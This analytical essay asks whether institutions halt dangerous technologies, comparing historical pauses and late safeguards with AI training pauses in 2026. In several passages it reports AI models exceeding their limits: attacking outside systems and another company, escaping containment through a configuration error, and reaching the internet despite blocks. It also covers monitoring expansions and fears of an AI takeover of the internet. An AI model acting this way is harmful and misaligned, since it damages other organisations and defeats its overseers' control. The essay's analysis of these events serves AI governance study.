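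*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) asks whether protest can restrain a technology, drawing on geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case and guessed how much protest had changed the odds, which a reply under the paper explains as the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. The guesses were 30 to 60 percentage points for the cancellation of SCoPEx, Harvard's geoengineering experiment; 30 to 50 for Europe's unofficial moratorium on modified crops; 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power; and 1 to 15 for Sweden's 1968 decision not to build nuclear weapons.

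These are honest guesses, and Harrison discloses having joined AI protests. But the study looked for cases where protest might have worked. Opponents of the Cannikin nuclear test, the Cassini probe and both colliders sued and lost. Including such failures would make activism look less effective.

Harrison's argument about which technologies to compare with AI is more persuasive. In his book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman concludes from the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the printing press, that containment nearly always fails. Harrison replies that individual tinkerers developed many of those, whereas a few very rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between states. Cases with similar builders and similar reasons for stopping are therefore better evidence of whether people can restrain AI. Harrison adds that even if every technology spreads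 eventually, a short pause may still be worthwhile.

### Twelve cases and three AI pauses

The table sorts the twelve cases by outcome and adds the three occasions in 2026 when AI companies stopped or postponed training. "Insiders" are people working on the project or in the same line of research.

| Case | Who could stop it | Large sum at stake | Accident beforehand | Insiders raised the alarm | Outcome |
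|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Project leaders | Yes | No | Yes | Proceeded after review |
| RHIC, 2000 | US government | Yes | No | No | Proceeded after review |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN | Yes | No | No | Proceeded after review |
| Cannikin, 1971 | US government | Yes | No | No | Overrode dissent |
| Cassini, 1997 | NASA | Yes | Yes, in 1964 | No | Overrode dissent |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Biologists | No | No | Yes | Paused for seven months |
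| Altered bacteria, 1984 | NIH or a court | No | No | No | Paused for nearly three years |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Flu researchers | No | No | No | Paused for about a year |
| Pathogen funding, 2014 | US government | No | Yes | No | Paused for about three years |
| Pathogen funding, 2025 | US government | No | None established | No | Stopped, not resumed |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | Harvard | No | No | No | Stopped, not resumed |
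| Mirror life, 2024 | Biologists and funders | No | No | Yes | Stopped, not resumed |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paused for two weeks, one run for longer |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paused for 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Paused until at least January |

### From counts to odds

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an outcome that has occurred k times in n cases as

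(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary case of each kind, so that a few cases that all go the same way can't produce a probability of 0% or 100%. On a quick reading, seven of the twelve non-AI cases were stops, and two of those, SCoPEx and mirror life, have lasted. The rule gives 8/14, or 57%, for any stop and 3/14, or 21%, for a lasting one.

The count of lasting stops is too low. NIH had not lifted the 2025 stop on dangerous pathogen research by mid-November 2026, and a new policy had turned part of it into a ban. Three stops have therefore lasted so far, raising the estimate to 4/14, or 29%.

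The halts that have lasted so far may still end. The 2025 stop was only about a year and a half old. The 2014 pause ran for more than three years, so it would also have counted as lasting at that age. The halt on mirror life is formally a conditional pause. Only SCoPEx ended with an announcement that the project was over, largely for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe.

SCoPEx is also a doubtful case, because the experiment itself was too small to cause a disaster. It is unclear whether the feared earthquake at Cannikin, or the escape of frost-preventing bacteria, would have killed many thousands of people. The next table shows how including or excluding these cases changes the odds.

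| Cases counted | Stopped at all | Laplace estimate | Still stopped | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve, quick reading | 7 of 12 | 57% | 2 of 12 | 21% |
| The twelve, corrected | 7 of 12 | 57% | 3 of 12 | 29% |
| Without SCoPEx | 6 of 11 | 54% | 2 of 11 | 23% |
| Without SCoPEx, and with the 2025 stop as a pause | 6 of 11 | 54% | 1 of 11 | 15% |
| Without SCoPEx, Cannikin and the altered bacteria | 5 of 9 | 55% | 2 of 9 | 27% |
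| Colliders merged into one case, pathogen stops into another | 5 of 9 | 55% | 3 of 9 | 36% |
| With four more projects that went ahead | 7 of 16 | 44% | 3 of 16 | 22% |
| With the three AI pauses | 10 of 15 | 65% | 3 of 15 | 24% |
| With the AI pauses and the 2023 open letter | 10 of 16 | 61% | 3 of 16 | 22% |

The four extra projects are the underwater bomb test of 1946, the Bevalac accelerator, and the Galileo and Ulysses probes. They have about as good a claim to a place in the sample as Cassini and RHIC, and including them brings the chance of any stop below one half. (The AI rows treat Anthropic's delay as temporary. Counting it as still stopped would raise 24% to 29%.)

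Adding only the AI pauses skews the estimate, because it leaves out the occasions when companies carried on. The 2023 letter is one such occasion, since no laboratory paused in response, and every large training run since then could count as another. If there had been thirty of them, adding them to the twelve cases and the three pauses would make 10 stops in 45 decisions, and the estimate would fall to 23%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a case is defined as a whole technology, a public controversy or a single decision to switch on a machine.

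### Why the odds are weak

Even if the twelve cases had been a random sample, they would give only a rough estimate of how often institutions stop a technology. On the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, the 95% range is 32% to 81% for any stop and 9% to 54% for a lasting one.

These are also famous cases, and it is unclear which way that biases the count. People remember the gene-splicing moratorium because scientists stopped, and the colliders because newspapers wrote about the end of the world. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons but mostly forget the ones that were never built, so historians probably undercount restraint. That is plausible, but quiet decisions to carry on also leave few records. The Bevalac committee's report, for example, is missing. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common.

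The cases also influenced one another. CERN's reviewers relied on measurements from RHIC, the flu dispute of 2012 led into the funding pause of 2014, and opponents of mirror life issued their declaration at a meeting marking the anniversary of the gene-splicing conference. A group that copies an earlier decision adds less evidence than one that decides independently, so it is reasonable to merge related cases, even though that leaves only nine.

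Motives are harder to correct for. The gene splicers worried about safety but also wanted to keep regulators away. The 2025 order stopped tuberculosis studies that had little to do with a new pandemic. Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a government gave up a weapon only because it would never have worked. But his own examples show how hard it is to separate the causes. He attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, though poor batteries could explain much of it. Some delays happen without anyone intending them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

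Even with perfect records, the rate of stopping would be hard to interpret, because it depends on both how cautious institutions are and how dangerous the projects looked after someone had studied them. CERN had strong evidence that the LHC was safe, so its decision to go ahead is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a frightening result.

### What separated the stops from the go-aheads?

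A single authority can halt a project, but having one does not seem to make a halt likely. Each of the five projects that went ahead had a single government or organisation in control. Flu researchers and mirror-life biologists stopped even though no single authority controlled them, but few groups in either field could do the work.

It may matter more whether the people deciding also want the project to succeed. NASA and CERN judged the safety of their own machines, while a court blocked the altered bacteria and an outside committee recommended suspending SCoPEx's Swedish flights. This fits Korzekwa's point about blame, since neither the court nor the committee would have got much credit for a successful experiment. But judges with no stake in Cannikin or Cassini let both proceed, and the gene splicers stopped work they badly wanted to do.

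Rivalry explains less about whether institutions halt than people in a race tend to think. The judges who allowed the Cannikin nuclear test cited national security, but other projects went ahead without a race. Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, and no comparable race drove Cassini or the colliders. Other groups halted despite having rivals. Gene-splicing researchers competed fiercely and still paused together. Kazakhstan inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and had given them up by 1995 despite its fear of Russia. It received American money and technical help and, in Harrison's account, faced some pressure from a domestic protest movement. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training while competitors continued. Rivalry may have kept those pauses short, though three examples can't establish that.

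In the twelve cases, the five projects that went ahead were exactly the five expensive ones. Cassini, RHIC and the LHC were all very expensive machines that were ready to use by the time of the final decision. Biologists had nothing on that scale ready when they paused gene splicing, and neither did Harvard when it kept its balloon on the ground. If money made no difference, the chance of such a perfect match would be 1 in 792. Merging the related cases raises that chance to 1 in 126, and trying six explanations on the same table gives up to six chances of a lucky match, which raises it to about 1 in 21.

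The same table supports other explanations equally well. All five projects that went ahead were in physics or engineering, and all seven that stopped were in biology or climate science. For four of the five, experts could offer a calculation that made disaster look extremely unlikely, while the biologists had either no figures or figures they could not agree on. Twelve cases are not enough to separate the effect of money from the effect of a reassuring calculation.

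Cases outside the twelve show that large financial stakes do not always prevent a halt. Germany closed working reactors after Fukushima, although Harrison reports that a law passed the year before had promised their owners about €73 billion in extra profits. European protesters defeated the makers of genetically modified crops despite the companies' heavy spending on advertising and lobbying. In both cases the pressure came from voters or consumers, whom the companies could not overrule. The AI companies also stopped with a great deal at stake, but only for days or weeks.

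*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the same factor to explain why no past case is a good model for a years-long global halt to AI. The technologies people gave up often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before the point where development must stop. A reader of Grace's later post *We can prevent progress* adds two more obstacles: AI risk lacks a scientific consensus or a convincing concrete example, and a halt would need fast global coordination. None of Grace's precedents, the reader argues, combines all three. Another reader answers that many precedents involved high costs or international coordination, and that calling a consensus impossible because it doesn't exist yet is self-fulfilling. These are fair replies to the individual obstacles, but they don't address the claim that no precedent combines all three.

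Only one of the seven non-AI stops, the 2014 funding pause, came shortly after a visible accident, in this case lapses at federal laboratories. The other six followed no established accident. Cassini flew despite the plutonium accident of 1964. Accidents seem to matter more when a costly technology is already running. Fukushima preceded the German closures, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed a breach by its own models. The model that escaped in September had exploited a configuration error, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

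Korzekwa also suggests that opponents may cite memorable disasters only because they help to win arguments. Harrison traces Europe's backlash against genetically modified crops partly to mad cow disease and to Dolly, the cloned sheep. Neither involved a modified crop, which suggests that an event can trigger opposition to a technology without being relevant to it.

The condition for restarting helps explain how long a halt lasts, though not why it began. The gene splicers needed to agree on precautions, NIH needed to assess the altered bacteria, and officials needed to write rules for pathogen research. These tasks could be finished, and all three kinds of work resumed. Mirror life, however, would need convincing proof that it poses no severe risk, and SCoPEx needed to consult people who opposed it. OpenAI could meet its conditions itself, and *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*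 (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with the internet blocked. The 2025 halt is the exception, because it was supposed to end when officials wrote a new policy, but the policy they wrote banned some of the work.

Institutions stopped only slightly more often when insiders raised the alarm. They stopped in two of the three non-AI cases with insider warnings (67%) and in five of the other nine (56%), a gap that one different outcome could erase. It may matter more whether the insiders control the work. The gene splicers and the mirror-life biologists could stop their own experiments, and they did so without waiting for a law. Teller could only pass his worry up to Oppenheimer and Compton, and the Thiokol engineers, who knew the shuttle's seals better than anyone, could not stop the launch of *Challenger*.

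## Have safeguards come before dangerous capabilities?

The record gives little reason to expect safeguards to be working before a technology can cause a catastrophe, though institutions that press on with a dangerous technology often assume they will be. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities 12 years before governments founded an agency to keep civilian nuclear technology out of weapons, and OpenAI widened its monitoring of AI models only after some of them had attacked another company. The record is better for gene splicing, whose rules came after the first experiments but years before the first commercial product. Restrictions on mirror life have come well before anyone can create it, but nobody has a defence that would work if someone ignored them.

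The assumption that safeguards will come before dangerous capabilities combines three claims: that people will recognise the danger before the capability exists, that they can build a protection in the time left, and that the institution will wait until the protection is ready. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

### Three ways to be too late

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that could work alone on one problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access. The company was able to build these safeguards and willing to wait for them, but it did not recognise the danger or know which safeguards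 it needed until it used the model.

Biologists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria early and stopped working towards them, but they know of no reliable defence, so for now waiting is their only safeguard.

In the mid-1950s, new batteries with an unlimited shelf life let the American military store nuclear bombs with their power source already inside. Safety then depended heavily on a switch that kept the batteries disconnected. In 1954 Del Olson, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical parts, reported problems with one of these switches that threatened the production schedule. According to a history by a former Sandia employee, published by the National Security Archive (2022), a vice president made clear that he would accept some loss of safety to avoid a delay. Olson and his colleagues fixed the switch in time anyway.

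Sandia's engineers also disagreed about whether a bomb needed one such switch or two, and both designs went into the stockpile. In 1961 a B-52 carrying two bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and only one safety mechanism held on one of them. TEPCO was less lucky. It kept the Fukushima reactors running without extra protection against a tsunami, and in 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns there.

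### Nuclear controls arrived in pieces

Some officials foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led America's wartime science effort, warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they thought only international agreements could provide security. Their forecast was close, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Trinity test.

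The table measures how long after Trinity each of the main controls came.

| Date | Step | Time since Trinity | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1946 | US proposes the Baruch Plan | 11 months | Any country building bombs |
| 29 July 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) founded | 12 years | Military use of civilian nuclear aid |
| 6 June 1962 | Kennedy orders coded locks for weapons in NATO | Nearly 17 years | Unauthorised use of a weapon, or its seizure by an ally |
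| 5 March 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | Over 24 years | More countries acquiring bombs |

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious of these. It grew out of a report, written mainly by Oppenheimer, that proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and control the plants that could make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and discuss inspection later. Neither side changed its position in six months of debate, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

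Both governments kept working on bombs while they negotiated, so neither was waiting for a safeguard. The proposed safeguard also probably would not have lasted. Summerscales explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that the plan depended on uranium being scarce, and by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it. An authority that owned every known mine in 1946 would have had to keep acquiring new ones.

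The IAEA had a narrower job. The 1946 report had described inspection and policing as poor methods of control, but the agency relies on them today, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant. The agency came out of Atoms for Peace, a programme that also spread the danger the agency was supposed to contain. Under the programme, the United States shared reactor technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received help for peaceful purposes and later built bombs.

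The coded locks are the best nuclear example of an institution waiting for a safeguard, though it waited only for plans to install them. American nuclear weapons had been in Western Europe since 1954. Inspectors reportedly found a German aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs aboard, a German pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry guarding it. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for the weapons already there as well as for new ones. Yet in 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had no lock. The military finished installing the locks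 in 1976, 22 years after the first weapons arrived.

Five countries already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. According to CVCE's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), the other members promised not to acquire one, and the IAEA checks that they comply. The treaty probably made the world safer, but it could do little about existing arsenals. None of the four measures could have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, which the United States carried out three weeks after Trinity, the first nuclear test.

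### How long were the other lags?

The next table applies the same test to the other technologies. For AI, it treats the hacking ability that OpenAI's models showed in July 2026 as the dangerous capability.

| Case | Danger recognised | Capability | Protection | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | 1971 | 1973 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 3 years late |
| Contagious bird flu | 2011 | 2011 | First US policies, 2013; review panel, 2017 | About 1½ years late; 6 for the panel |
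| Fukushima reactors | 2002 | Plant opened in 1971 | Stricter national rules, 2013 | 42 years late |
| Mirror life | 1992 | Perhaps 2036 to 2056 | US funding ban, 2026 | 10 to 30 years early |
| AI hacking | 2023 | By July 2026 | Wider monitoring, August 2026 | Weeks late |

These lags depend on which capability one counts. The rules for gene splicing came three years after the first hybrid molecules in bacteria. But those experiments used small flasks, and the rules came six years before the first medicine made by gene splicing, human insulin, won American approval in 1982. For Fukushima, the 11 years between the government panel's warning and the new rules are a fairer measure than the 42 years between the plant's opening and those rules. The tsunami came in the ninth year after the warning.

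The short lag for AI is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI could respond in weeks only because it was extending a monitoring system it already had. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated the system on models in internal use and on its leading training runs, which it thought were the most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards it extended the system to all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. A safeguard that required new science would have taken longer, and even the improved defences failed to keep an agent off the internet in September.

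### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why control comes late. When a technology is new, people can still change or stop it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, companies and governments have built around it. By then, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

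Nuclear reactors fit the pattern in which evidence of a danger arrives only after a technology has become hard to give up. There was little evidence about meltdowns when the first plants were being designed, and by the time of Fukushima, Japan could close its reactors only by importing a great deal of expensive fuel. The atomic bomb is a poor fit because Vannevar Bush and James Conant foresaw the danger in 1944, before any country had an arsenal to give up. Early control still failed because the American and Soviet governments did not trust each other, so recognizing a danger early does not guarantee that it can be controlled early.

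Collingridge wanted societies to respond to his dilemma by preferring technologies whose mistakes they could correct, though the dilemma is easily mistaken for a reason to give up on control. He recommended keeping alternatives available. A country with several sources of electricity can close a faulty type of reactor sooner than a country that depends on that type. Genus and Stirling note that using many small units instead of a few huge ones makes it easier to keep alternatives available.

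*Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI using control theory. A thermostat is useful only if it measures the temperature soon enough to adjust the heating, and an overseer likewise needs information while there is still time to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the problem as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap G grows whenever AI improves faster than control does. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the equation can't tell anyone when to stop. It does show that there are two ways to close the gap: slow the first term or speed up the second.

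### Speeding up the protections

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, by advancing those that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Its model is climate policy, where governments support low-emission technologies that can replace dirtier ones. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for something similar in biology, including investment in AI that helps detect outbreaks and develop treatments. The think tank IFP recommends developing verification technology faster, because countries would need it to check that others were keeping an AI agreement.

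This approach avoids some of the drawbacks of a halt, since a better vaccine is useful even if the feared pandemic never comes. But it requires people to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Atoms for Peace shows how hard that can be, because a reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a reason to worry about slowing science in general. Suppose large organisations mostly defend and small ones mostly attack, and the small ones are T years behind. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

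(s / o) × (1 + g)^T

where s and o are the shares of new capabilities that help defenders and attackers. With equal shares and a 20-year delay, defenders have a lead of about 1.8 to 1 when science grows by 3% a year, but only 1.2 to 1 when it grows by 1%. Slower science lets attackers catch up.

The argument is weaker if AI gives small groups quick access to new capabilities. If they could immediately use half of what they would otherwise have to wait for, the leads would shrink to about 1.3 and 1.1. If they could use all of it, the speed of science would make no difference. The model also doesn't cover accidents inside a leading laboratory, where the danger comes from the organisation that is furthest ahead. Although the argument is a good one against slowing everything, it is a poor reason not to slow a particular technology while defences against it catch up.

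### Amodei's case for slowing now

In September, Amodei (2026), who heads a company building AI, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

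Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. "What would you do with the extra time?" he asks. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about such behavior. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

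He is probably right about alignment research, but safeguards include much more than that. Some of the protections that OpenAI strengthened after the July attack were fairly ordinary: isolating computers from the internet, removing vulnerable shared services and monitoring more of its own work. Engineers could have started on these in 2023 without a misbehaving model to study. Governments could have used a six-month pause to write laws or develop ways to verify an agreement. It is unclear whether anyone would have done these things during a pause, and companies didn't need one to improve their security.

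*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company in charge gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it tends to go too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may scale at each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly than the cap allows.

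Koh and Sanguanmoo then let protections develop over time as well. In their model, a dangerous technology becomes safe at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale it has reached and t is the date. They assume that λ never rises with l, because harms are harder to fix at large scale. In his argument about 2023, Amodei assumes nearly the reverse, at least for alignment, because he thinks researchers make more progress once models are capable enough to study. If he is right, a pause is worth more later. If Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption is closer to the truth, the early years were the easiest time to make the technology safe. Both assumptions may be true of different safeguards, since capable models are necessary for alignment research but not for diplomacy.

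### Learning by building, or running out of time

Some people would go further than Amodei and say that we can learn how to protect against a technology only by building and using it. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this, since the company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. NASA's engineers also discovered many of the shuttle's faults by flying it. But OpenAI didn't need a more powerful model to learn this. It gave one model limited use under supervision, found the problems, and then stopped to fix them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that companies may have to slow down so that society can "harden" against new abilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

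Learning by building also works only if the early failures are survivable, and a release of mirror bacteria might not be.

Other critics think that waiting for capable models leaves too little time. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, criticizes his strategy for relying on humanity pulling through at the last minute, like Inspector Clouseau. *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, a response to another Amodei essay, published in June, argues that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI because restricting its release would come too late.

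Amodei's own figures partly support these critics. He expected the danger of a takeover of the internet in 6 to 12 months, and wanted one or two extra years to prepare. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is about 6% to 12% of that extra time. The rest would have to come from longer delays or from his plan's later steps, in which American companies coordinate with one another and democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Nuclear diplomats took almost 24 years to get from the Baruch Plan to a working Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even at ten times that speed, AI diplomats would take more than two years.
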